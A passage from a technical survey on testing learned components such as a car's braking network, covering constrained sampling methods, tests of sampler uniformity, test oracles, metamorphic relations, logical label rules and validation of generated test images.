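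The circuit's states are numbered 0 to 3. After four steps from state 0, two sequences have state 1 in the middle and at the end, four have state 1 in the middle and state 2 at the end, and one has state 2 in both places. TraceSampler picks these combinations with probabilities 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. The second combination has two possible first halves and two possible second halves, so each of its four sequences has probability 4/7 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/7. For longer sequences, TraceSampler divides each half again in the same way. A solver then finds the inputs that produce the chosen states.

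TraceSampler stores the counts in decision diagrams, which are compressed tables, and needs one diagram for each doubling of the sequence length. In the experiments, it handled sequences of a few hundred steps and was the fastest method on more than 90 percent of the benchmarks. The diagrams can still become too large. The method also needs a finite-state model, which a driving simulator doesn't provide.

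Even a uniform choice of sequences can miss a state that few of them visit. Bernard, Héam and Kouchnarenko (2018), in *An Approximation-based Approach for the Random Exploration of Large Models*, compared several ways of drawing paths through models of communication protocols. For one model with 86 states, visiting every state took an average of 2,451 random walks, which choose each step separately, but only 92 uniformly drawn paths. For another model, with 120 states, it took 51 random walks and 116 uniformly drawn paths. A third method first chooses a state, with probabilities that make the least-visited state as likely as possible, and then draws a uniform path through it. This method needed 30 paths for the first model and 50 for the second. An engineer who cares mainly about reaching every state is therefore better served by a method designed to do so.

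### Text from language models

A language model can write varied test inputs, such as programs or database scripts, but many will break the rules of the format. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for test files for the database engine SQLite. Only 2 of 500 satisfied their grammar, so rejection sampling would need about 250 attempts per valid file.

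The usual remedy is masking. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step a parser blocks every token that would make a legal ending impossible. This is fast, and any text it completes is legal, but it changes the relative probabilities of the legal texts. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five bits, where the legal strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model produces all 32 possible strings with equal probability, each legal one should have probability 1/17. With masking, the model chooses 0 first half the time, and the mask then forces the other four zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

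*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula. Masking divides a text's original probability by the product, over all steps, of the permitted tokens' total probability. For 00000, both bits are permitted at the first step, so the total is 1. At each of the other four steps, only one bit is permitted, with probability 1/2, so the product is 1/16 and the text's probability rises from 1/32 to 1/32 ÷ 1/16 = 1/2. The probability rises most for texts where the mask excluded most of the model's probability at many steps.

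Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues correct the distribution with a Markov chain. They start with a masked output, cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending with masking, and decide at random whether to keep the new version. If P is the model's original probability and q the probability of proposing one text from another, they accept a move from w to w′ with probability

min(1, P(w′)q(w | w′) / (P(w)q(w′ | w))).

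The simplest version of the chain proposes a completely rewritten text at each step. In the five-bit example, it accepts every move away from 00000 but only one in 16 proposed moves to it. The probability of 00000 falls from 50 percent to 27 percent after one step and 7 percent after five, close to the correct 5.9 percent. Real texts may need more steps, and we can't tell from the chain how many are enough.

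The generated files served as starting points for AFL++, a tool that makes random changes to test files and runs the program on them. With masking alone, the tests reached 28.3 percent of the branches in SQLite's code. Ten steps of the best version of the chain raised this to 33.7 percent. The target distribution is based on the model's own, which is only a stand-in for what a tester wants, and the versions that came closest to it did not reach the most branches.

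*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARS, a method that keeps the exactness of rejection sampling and uses each attempt to improve later ones. CARS lets the model generate a string freely, then records every prefix that the attempt has shown cannot lead to a legal string, including those ending in illegal tokens the model could have chosen along the way. It blocks those prefixes in later attempts. Suppose the model generates 00110 in the five-bit example. CARS rules out strings that start with 001 or 01, which have a total probability of 3/8. Removing them raises the chance that the next attempt is legal from 53 to 85 percent. The remaining strings keep their relative probabilities, so the distribution is exact from the first sample.

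On one XML task, CARS needed 440 attempts to produce 100 legal files, while plain rejection sampling failed to produce 100 in 2,000 attempts. CARS works poorly when errors appear late in a text, because each failure then rules out very little. On one SQLite task, it didn't produce 100 legal files within 2,000 attempts with any of the models Parys and colleagues report for that task.

Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, estimates the correction in advance. The ideal correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a legal output. In the example, that chance is 1/16 after an initial 0 and 1 after an initial 1, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17. SHIM trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs to predict this chance from the parser's state and the next token. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, it brought the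 distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. One version took 2.5 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, an earlier method that adjusts the probabilities as it samples. Results on database queries were mixed, and masking alone was best for one of the four. SHIM also needs enough legal outputs to learn from, and at the rate of 2 in 500, its training set would contain only about four.

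### Testing a sampler

*Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) points out that a proof of uniformity covers an algorithm but not the program that implements it. The obvious way to check the program is a chi-squared test, which compares how often each solution appears with the equal counts expected from a uniform sampler. The test is reliable only if each solution is expected to appear at least five times, so a formula with 1,000 solutions needs 5,000 samples, and a braking system with 10^10 legal scenes would need 50 billion.

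Tests that need less computation compare a single property of the sample, such as the number of variables that are true, with its expected value. A flawed sampler can pass these tests more easily, just as a generator that alternates between 0 and 1 produces equal numbers of each but is completely predictable. Zeyen and colleagues therefore applied five tests to seven samplers. They judged only UniGen3, a later version of UniGen, to be uniform, even though another of the seven, SPUR, also comes with a proof.

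The Barbarik test, described in *On Testing of Samplers* (2020), needs far fewer samples. It takes one solution from the sampler under test and one from a trusted uniform sampler, then builds a new formula whose solutions fall into two equal groups, one corresponding to each original solution. It runs the sampler under test on this new formula. A uniform sampler will draw from each group about half the time, while a biased one will tend to draw more often from the group corresponding to the solution it produced earlier. With high probability, Barbarik accepts nearly uniform samplers and rejects those far from uniform, but the rejection guarantee holds only if the sampler behaves the same way on the new formula as on the original. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) calls an efficient test without any such assumption "too good to be true".

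The developers of another sampler, CMSGen, adjusted its settings until Barbarik's results were satisfactory. CMSGen was nevertheless among the six samplers that Zeyen and colleagues did not find uniform. An engineer who tunes a sampler with one test should judge the result with a different test.

### Choosing a sampler

Before choosing, the engineer should check whether she needs to sample at all. In *fault*, Truong, Herbst and colleagues (2020) tested 16-bit addition on a small arithmetic unit. They checked that if both inputs are below 32,768, the result is at least as large as each input. A model checker, a tool that searches for a proof or a counterexample, proved this for all of the roughly one billion permitted pairs in 1.6 seconds. Testing just 100 random pairs took 2.3 seconds with rejection sampling and 2.8 with an SMT sampler. When Truong and colleagues swapped the codes for addition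 and subtraction, the model checker found the error in 1.2 seconds, about as fast as the SMT sampler and faster than rejection sampling, which took 2.9. The engineer needs sampling for systems like the braking system, where a proof isn't feasible.

A tester who needs to sample can estimate p, the fraction of random inputs that are legal, by drawing 10,000 inputs and counting the legal ones. Rejection sampling is often fast enough even when p is small. If one draw takes a millisecond and rendering a scene takes ten seconds, a thousand rejected draws add a tenth to the time per scene.

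| Inputs and constraints | Method | Distribution | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if legal inputs are common enough | Rejection sampling, with pruning where possible | Exactly as specified | Very slow for small p, and endless for p = 0 |
| Yes-or-no values or numbers of fixed size, with few legal inputs | Hashing, such as UniGen | Uniform within a stated tolerance | Too many independent variables |
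| Continuous values, with few legal inputs | Hit-and-run | Uniform in the limit | Undetected failure to reach some regions |
| Integers without a limit | HighDiv | Unknown, but varied | Failure rates that have no clear meaning |
| Sequences of states in a finite model | TraceSampler | Uniform | Decision diagrams that grow too large |
| Text, if most errors appear early | CARS | The language model's own, restricted to legal text | Too many rejections |
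| Text, if legal outputs are very rare | Masking with a Markov chain | Approaches the language model's own | No sign of when to stop |

Several of these methods produce uniform samples, but the engineer may want a different distribution. *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015) reports that hashing can also handle weighted distributions, under mild assumptions about the weights. If she only needs to set a few broad proportions, such as rain in 30 percent of the scenes, she can instead toss a biased coin to choose between two sets of constraints, as the standard generator in control improvisation does.

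## Labelling the data and defining legal outputs

Once a sampler has produced an image for the braking system, the engineer still has to decide whether the network's answer to it is right. "Output space" can mean either the inputs that the generator produces, whose distribution she controls with the methods above, or the answers that the learned component may give. These answers also need a specification, which can go wrong in the same way as a specification of inputs. An output is legal if it satisfies the written rules, and correct if a competent person would accept it.

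### Why an exact rule is unavailable

An arithmetic unit has a simple test oracle, because another program can do the same addition. An exact oracle for the braking system's network would be a program that could correctly determine whether any image shows a lorry. If the engineer had such a program, she could use it in the car instead of the network.

In machine learning, labelled examples usually take the place of a specification, which Seshia and colleagues call "data as specification". Each label applies only to its own image, so the labels don't determine the correct output for a newly generated one.

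Software testers met this difficulty much earlier and call it the test oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. A tester can easily check that the route exists, but not that it is the shortest. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes the problem as a major bottleneck for driving systems. Engineers work around it with partial oracles, which catch only some wrong answers.

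### Labels from the scene description

A scenario program places a lorry before the renderer draws it, so the engineer already knows its distance and lane, and can calculate which part of the image it should occupy without anyone labelling the image by hand. The label matches the scene description exactly, but it may be wrong for what the camera can see.

If a car stands directly behind the lorry, the description lists two vehicles but the image shows only one. An oracle that expects both would fail the network for missing a car that isn't visible, and training on such images would teach it to report cars without evidence. Distance causes a similar problem. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide covers 18 pixels at 100 metres and only 6 at 300, and fog may hide it completely.

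If the renderer can record which object each pixel belongs to, the engineer can count each object's visible pixels and accept either answer in doubtful cases. For example, the network must report a car that is at least 20 pixels wide and at least 30 percent visible, and must not report a car where the scene has none. If a car is smaller or less visible than that, the network may report it or not. These thresholds are arbitrary, and accepting either answer can hide serious errors. A child stepping out from behind a parked van may be only 20 percent visible, but the braking system should still react.

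### Relations between outputs

Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs on related inputs. If every road is open in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If a program returns 34 kilometres one way and 31 the other, it has made a mistake, and the tester doesn't need to know the true distance. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

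R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the program, R_in relates the two inputs and R_out relates the two outputs. A violation doesn't reveal which output is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) notes that the error may lie in the original image, the modified one or both. Passing proves little either, since a program that always returned zero would satisfy the relation about distances.

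Some relations require the output to stay the same and others require it to change. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, used both kinds on models that turn an instruction and camera images into a robot's movements. The robot's path should hardly change if the instruction says "grab" in place of "pick", if someone adds an object far from the target, or if the light changes slightly. It should change if the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple" or if the apple moves. For a displacement Δp of the apple, they require

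α‖Δp‖ ≤ D ≤ β‖Δp‖,

where D measures how far apart the two paths are. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, moving the apple 10 centimetres should shift the path by 5 to 15. The relation for "don't pick the apple" is much weaker, because it only requires a sufficiently different path. A robot that knocked the apple off the table could pass.

The usual oracle for these robots checks the final state, such as whether the robot is holding the apple, so it can miss a collision on the way. Valle and colleagues recommend combining it with metamorphic relations.

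A more serious objection is that the modified input may have a different correct answer. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three language models from 2023 and 2024. The relations failed in 18 percent of the tests. The researchers inspected 967 violations and found that 62 percent were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a modification that changed the text too much or too little. For example, a relation about spelling mistakes changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

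The relations also missed many errors, because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so its answers were easy to compare. The original answer was wrong but the relation held in 23 percent of these tests, while the original answer was wrong and the relation was violated in only 6 percent.

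With a scenario program, the engineer can change one parameter and render the scene again, so she knows exactly how the two scenes differ. She still has to judge whether the difference should change the network's answer. Thin fog shouldn't, but thick fog may hide a lorry. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) counts any deviation after a meaning-preserving change as a fault, which is reasonable only if the change does preserve the meaning. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) ignores minor and small deviations and leaves experts to set the thresholds. One-sided relations avoid some of these judgements. For example, adding fog to an empty road should never make the network report a lorry, however thick the fog is.

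### Conditions that every correct answer meets

A partial postcondition is a rule that every correct output satisfies, though some wrong outputs may satisfy it too. For example, Mozumder and colleagues require that the car not accelerate when a vehicle is within ten metres.

Bad models can satisfy a loose postcondition. A network that always outputs zero acceleration, for example, never violates the ten-metre rule. The engineer can exclude that network by adding an opposing requirement, such as accelerating at a green light when the road is clear. But a network that lets the car coast towards a stationary lorry at 25 metres per second still satisfies the ten-metre rule until the car crashes.

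Building the rule into the network doesn't help if the rule is too weak. *CAffNet* (2026) describes networks whose outputs always satisfy given linear constraints, but warns that this doesn't ensure the constraints are complete.

### From a rule for the car to a rule for the network

An engineer can specify what the whole car must do, even though nobody can define a lorry in pixels. In *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, Seshia (2017) recommends specifying the system that contains the network, with a rule such as G(distance > Δ), meaning that the distance must always exceed Δ, and then working back to the situations where the network's output matters.

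For the braking system, Φ requires the car to stay more than five metres from the obstacle. Suppose the car travels at speed v towards a stationary lorry, brakes at a constant rate a, and takes t seconds to start braking after the network reports the lorry. It covers vt metres before the brakes act and v²/(2a) while stopping. The network must therefore report the lorry while it is still more than

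5 + vt + v²/(2a)

metres away. The table gives this distance, to the nearest metre, for a delay of half a second. It assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one.

| Speed (m/s) | Latest detection, dry road (m) | Latest detection, wet road (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 23 |
| 15 | 29 | 41 |
| 20 | 44 | 65 |
| 25 | 62 | 96 |
| 30 | 84 | 133 |

Other sensors narrow the range of distances at which the car depends on the network. The car that Dreossi and colleagues modelled has radar with a range of 30 metres, so it needs the camera only for obstacles farther away. By the formula, radar alone is enough at 15 metres per second on a dry road. At 25 metres per second, the car needs 57 metres to stop, so detecting the lorry by radar at 30 metres is too late.

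The derived rule applies to a sequence of images. At 25 metres per second and ten frames per second, the car moves 2.5 metres between frames, so the network receives about 15 images of the lorry between 100 and 62 metres. Missing the lorry in the first ten frames does no harm if the network then detects it reliably. An oracle that judged each image separately would count ten failures. If the controller waits for three detections in a row, the car travels another five metres, so the first detection must come before the lorry is 67 metres away.

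Real controllers are more complicated, so Dreossi and colleagues use simulation to find the relevant situations. They run the system once with an imaginary classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. The real classifier's output can matter only in situations where the car is safe with the first and unsafe with the second. The simulation's results can differ sharply from those of a simple formula. At 25 miles per hour (11 metres per second), the formula gives a latest detection distance of about 20 metres, well within radar range. In their model, whose controller moves through warning and braking modes, a missed detection at 40 metres ended in a collision. Another classifier missed a car 4.88 metres away, which made no difference because the system doesn't use the camera at that range.

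The derived rule also allows a network to report a lorry in every image, so the engineer needs a second rule for the car, such as not braking on an empty road. The derived rule does not define a lorry either. In a simulation, the scene description supplies the definition, subject to the visibility problems already described.

The method is more exact for a neural network that takes speeds and distances as inputs and controls the car. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives arithmetic constraints on such a network from a proof that the car is safe. An engineer can use these constraints to block unsafe outputs as the car drives or to verify the network.

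### How close a run comes to breaking the rule

A yes-or-no oracle treats a car that stops 5.1 metres from the lorry and one that stops 30 metres away as equally good. Signal temporal logic also has a numerical version, in which each formula has a robustness value ρ. If ρ is positive, the run satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the run violates it. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

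- For "d > 5" at one moment, ρ is d − 5.
- For "not", the sign changes.
- For "A and B", ρ is the smaller of the two values.
- For G ("at every moment"), ρ is the lowest value over the run.

For G(d > 5), ρ is thus the smallest distance in the run minus five. The table describes a car that starts 30 metres from the lorry at 15 metres per second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It starts braking after 0.5 seconds in run A and after 0.7 seconds in run B.

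| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in run A (m) | 30.0 | 22.5 | 15.9 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Distance in run B (m) | 30.0 | 22.5 | 15.3 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

In run A, ρ = 6.4 − 5 = 1.4, so the car obeys the rule with 1.4 metres to spare. In run B, ρ = 3.4 − 5 = −1.6, so a delay of two frames at ten frames per second is enough to break the rule. A search for failures can look for changes to the scene that lower ρ.

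The value is less meaningful when a formula combines quantities measured in different units. Suppose the rule also limits braking to 9 metres per second squared. Run A has 1.4 metres to spare on distance and 2 metres per second squared on braking, and the "and" rule takes the smaller number. The engineer has to scale the two quantities first, and her choice of scale affects which runs count as close to failure.

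### Logical rules on the labels

Some wrong answers contradict themselves, so an oracle can reject them without using the image. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides rules for catching such contradictions in the labels given to 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. The task is to put boxes around road users and traffic lights and give each box a subset of 41 labels for the agent, its actions and its location. Under the rules, for example, a traffic light can't be both red and green, and anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist.

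They wrote a set of rules by hand, removed any that followed from the others, and kept only those that every human-made label in the data set satisfied. This left 243 rules, of which 214 just forbid two labels from occurring together. The rules allow 4,985,868 combinations of labels, or about one in 440,000 of the 2^41 possible combinations.

The last step excludes rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which real pedestrians break. It also makes the rules depend on mistakes in the labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some things were wrongly labelled as doing both. A rule can also remain because the videos happen to contain no exception. One remaining rule is that a cyclist can't brake, although the data set's definition of "brake" includes any agent that is slowing down.

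They tested six video models of the time. Each model gives every label a score between 0 and 1 and outputs the labels whose scores exceed a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 percent of the predictions broke at least one rule. Many of these violations may be due to missing labels. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, which require an agent and a location, and most predictions broke about two. But all six models also output traffic lights that were red and green at once.

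Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two ways of using the rules. The first adds a penalty for broken rules during training. In one version, if a model scores "red" at 0.9 and "green" at 0.8, the rule against having both is satisfied to degree (1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.8) = 0.3, so the penalty is 0.7. The second corrects the finished prediction, using a solver to find a legal set of labels close to it.

Only the repair guarantees legal outputs, and the training penalty barely reduced the number of violations. But the penalty produced nearly all the gain in performance. For the best model, average precision (a score out of 100 for correct labels on correctly placed boxes) rose from 30.78 to 31.78 with the penalty alone and to 31.81 with both the penalty and the repair. These scores are for the best settings, so the true gain may be smaller.

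Changing as few labels as possible lowered precision for all six models. If the contradictory labels "red" and "green" have scores of 0.95 and 0.55, removing either one resolves the contradiction with a single change, so the solver may remove the wrong one. Weighting each change by the label's score and the model's reliability on that label avoided the loss of precision.

Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, call ROAD-R's constraints very simple and generate harder ones artificially. In their experiments with yes-or-no outputs, repairing predictions by changing as few labels as possible raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points in the main comparison. The difference from ROAD-R probably comes from the scoring. Buleshnyi et al. count a prediction as correct only if every label is right, and their data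 obey all the constraints, so a prediction that breaks a constraint is already wrong and a repair can't make it worse. ROAD-R uses average precision, which gives credit for each label separately, so a repair that removes a correct label lowers the score.

A model that was not given the rules did better still. It predicts the labels one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, so it can learn which labels occur together. On the hardest setting, it raised accuracy by 7.5 points and broke the rules in 1.1 percent of predictions, compared with 10.5 percent for the ordinary network. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) reports a similar result on real data. An ordinary model broke the rules in 10 to 20 percent of predictions on four of 11 data sets, and the sequential model reduced this to zero or nearly zero. Neither result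 guarantees that every prediction will follow the rules, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest using a solver to repair the predictions at the end.

Layers that correct the output inside the network were less successful. One raised accuracy by only 1.0 point in the hardest setting and lowered it by 1.6 points under the tightest rules. Rules also helped less as training data grew. The solver's repair added 6.1 points with 400 training examples and 1.7 with 16,000.

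A network that mislabels a lorry as a car moving away in its own lane is wrong but breaks none of the 243 rules in ROAD-R. One of the more precise models tested on ROAD-R also broke more rules than a less precise one. Legal outputs and correct outputs therefore need separate measurements, and *Position* (2026) recommends that benchmark designers report how often a model violates constraints alongside its accuracy.

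ROAD-R's rules refer only to the output, but the braking rule also depends on the input, which includes the car's speed and its distance to the lorry. Buleshnyi and colleagues' generator can produce rules of this kind. When they divided the inputs into more regions with different rules, the ordinary network made more errors and broke the rules more often.

Someone also has to write the rules, and *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) studies how to translate them automatically from plain language. In one of its driving tasks, the car may move forward exactly when nothing blocks the way and it has permission to go. Before a computer can check this, the translation must specify which combinations of lights, signs and obstacles count as permission. A mistake there would make the oracle reject correct answers or accept wrong ones.

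## Checking whether generated inputs are valid

A wrong answer from the braking system's network reveals a fault only if the image was valid. An image can be invalid even if its description satisfies the written constraints, because the constraints may have gaps, or a renderer or generative model may produce an unreadable image from a valid description. The network doesn't reject invalid images either, since it returns an answer for any image of the right size.

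*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if someone who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. An image can therefore be valid without being realistic. For example, a heavily edited photograph may look fake but still obviously show a dog.

An image can also be valid but have the wrong label, for example when a generator has turned an image labelled 8 into a clear 3. The engineer therefore has to check both whether the image belongs to the task and whether it still matches its label.

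### Ways to check

The most direct check is to show people a generated image and ask what they see, without telling them the intended label. This is slow, and people disagree about poor images.

Automated validators take less work than manual checking. Many model the distribution of the component's training data, often with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. A VAE trained on ordinary road scenes should rebuild similar scenes accurately and unfamiliar images badly, so the validator rejects any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

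Riccio and Tonella compared two such validators. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training data and sets the threshold to reject a chosen share of that data, 1 in 10,000 in this study. DAIV (distribution-aware input validation) also needs a set of anomalies, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates them from the training data.

Other validators compare a changed image with its original, pixel by pixel or through features that a trained network extracts, and reject it if the two differ too much. These validators can't check a scene that a scenario program composed from scratch, because it has no original. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, warn that simple distance measures often fail to capture human perception. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) point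 out in *FuzzInsight* that strict limits on pixel changes can also exclude fog, motion blur and changes in lighting.

### The 2022 comparison

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on three classification tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers cropped from street photographs (SVHN) and everyday photographs (ImageNet). Each generator produced images that were meant to show a 5 or a pizza but that the classifier labelled as something else. They used 100 images per generator for each digit task and 20 for pizzas, or 1,080 in all. Two people from a pool of 220 assessors each labelled the image or marked it as invalid. Riccio and Tonella dropped the 166 images whose assessors disagreed about validity.

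In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of images that people judged valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that kept the intended label.

| Generator | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, with patches and brightness changes | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, with faint noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
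| Sinvad | The latent point of a generative model | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | The first layers of a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | The control points of a vector drawing | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | Not applicable |

The generators failed in different ways. DeepXplore's brightness changes turned some digits almost completely white or black. Sinvad's house numbers looked natural, but only 9 percent of the valid ones still showed a 5, so many of the errors it seemed to find may have been correct answers. Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. DeepJanus's vector outlines suit white digits on a black background, but they turned house numbers into black-and-white sketches.

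On average, only 38 percent of the valid house numbers kept their label. The assessors may have misread some of the others. DLFuzz adds faint noise, which can hardly turn a 5 into another digit, so its 50 percent probably reflects how hard small, blurred photographs are to read.

The two automated validators accepted 84 percent of the images on average and agreed with people 78 percent of the time. People judged 819 of the remaining 914 images valid, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them 90 percent of the time. According to the study's counts, DAIV rejected 216 of the 819 valid images and only 40 of the 95 invalid ones. SelfOracle rejected 107 valid images and 29 invalid ones. All 29 invalid images were house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle rejected all but one of that generator's house numbers, valid or not.

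On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including some that people found meaningless. Their VAEs had learned so many small visual features from this varied dataset that they could rebuild almost anything. DAIV's anomaly set of celebrity face photographs didn't help, because its VAE rebuilt many of those well too.

DAIV had the opposite problem on MNIST, where it rejected images with slight background noise because the training images all have plain black backgrounds. It accepted only 10 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people judged valid, but it accepted all 18 that they judged invalid.

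### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, of which 840 are valid, and a validator is right 78 percent of the time on both valid and invalid images. It accepts 655 valid images and 35 invalid ones, so the invalid share falls from 16 to 5 percent. It also rejects about 185 valid images, which are 60 percent of all the images it rejects.

Real validators are rarely equally accurate on valid and invalid inputs. Over the whole 2022 study, SelfOracle accepted 87 percent of the valid images and 69 percent of the invalid ones. At those rates it would accept about 840 of the 1,000 images, and 13 percent of those accepted would be invalid, which is hardly better than using no filter. *XMutant* (2025) still used SelfOracle to check its generated images, citing SelfOracle's high agreement with people in a large comparative study, but it also used human assessors.

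### Newer generators and validators

Better image generators have not removed the problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared a VAE, a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model (Stable Diffusion 1.5) with the help of 364 assessors. They searched each model's latent space for images that the classifier got wrong. The table gives the diffusion model's results for the larger of two search steps.

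| Task | Images the classifier got wrong | Valid | Valid with the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only 162 of these 429 apparent failures were clearly genuine. For handwritten digits, the much simpler VAE produced 36 genuine failures from 99 images, three times as many as the diffusion model, which was originally trained on colour photographs.

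*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to photographs of power-line equipment, to test a defect-detection system. Only 54.2 percent of the 6,493 edited images in the final set were valid under a strict standard, which required a cracked insulator to stay cracked and an intact one to stay intact. Ordinary labellers couldn't judge this, so the company's experts reviewed every image that the labellers had passed.

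Validators have improved more clearly. In *DeepNaqqal* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues added a "valid" or "invalid" output to an existing image classifier and trained it on people's judgements. It matched those judgements on 98.0 percent of digits, 85.9 percent of house numbers and 96.1 percent of ImageNet photographs. GPT-5.1, given a written definition of validity but no examples, scored 78.2, 75.2 and 92.2 percent. The digits and house numbers came from the 2022 study, where accepting every input would have scored about 96 and 81 percent. On those two datasets, DeepNaqqal therefore did a few percentage points better than accepting every input, and GPT-5.1 did worse.

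A language model that can read images may be a more useful judge when it can compare the changed input with the original. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images, and uses a second model as the judge. Before seeing the tested model's output, the judge uses the original image, text and answer to decide whether the changed version should have the same answer. It confirmed 81.7 percent of the apparent failures, and people agreed with 88.8 to 94.6 percent of those confirmations. A change to the image and a change to the question can each be harmless alone but together alter the correct answer, so the judge has to check the combination separately.

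Judges of this kind are weaker on details. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with people on 348 of 365 questions about generated images. On 117 questions that required evidence from the image, it agreed on 80 when asked directly and on 107 when it first had to ground its answer in that evidence. Three different judge models agreed on more than 96 percent of the questions, so a second model may not catch many of the first one's mistakes.

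### The objection from rare inputs

Testers often want the inputs that a validator trained on ordinary data rejects. Vekariya and colleagues describe corner cases as rare inputs in low-probability regions of the input space. One of the scores in their test generator is −log f̂(x), where f̂(x) estimates how densely the training data cluster around x in the network's internal representation. The generator keeps changed images that raise this score, whereas a density-based validator would reject them for it.

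Filtering out invalid inputs can change the distribution the engineer specified. Suppose 2 percent of the generated scenes show an overturned lorry, and the validator accepts 95 percent of ordinary scenes but only 20 percent of those with an overturned lorry. After filtering, overturned lorries appear in about 0.4 percent of the remaining scenes.

The dispute is partly about what "valid" means. Ghobari and colleagues describe valid inputs as those that fall within the expected distribution and satisfy constraints defined by the training data. By that definition, it may be correct to reject the overturned lorry. Riccio and Tonella's definition suits safety testing better, because a braking system has to stop for the lorry even if the training set has no images of one. A high reconstruction error is still a reasonable sign that a person should check the image.

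Ghobari and colleagues' method, HiL-TV, trains a classifier on 13 measures of similarity between the original and changed images. It accepts the classifier's confident predictions, sends a batch of the others to a person, and retrains the classifier. On the power-line images, it reached 96 percent accuracy when people labelled 19.5 percent of the set, and 99 percent when they labelled 43 percent. At ten seconds an image, labelling takes about three and a half hours for the lower accuracy and nearly eight for the higher. For small public photographs, people had to label 48.8 and 82.1 percent to reach the same accuracies. A valid image that the classifier confidently rejects never reaches a person, so someone should also check a sample of the confident rejections.

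An engineer using a scenario program can instead check whether inputs are valid in the semantic feature space. A rule can accept a lorry lying on the road and reject one hovering above it, even if both are rare, and it needs no labelled images. But she has to write the rule, and it may have the same gaps as her original constraints. The rule also can't detect bad rendering, so she still has to look at some of the images.

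Retraining the validator is another option. Riccio and Tonella suggest adding faint noise to its training images, which might prevent the needless rejections on MNIST. Training it to accept overturned lorries would require images of overturned lorries, which the engineer may have lacked to begin with.

### Auditing a generated set

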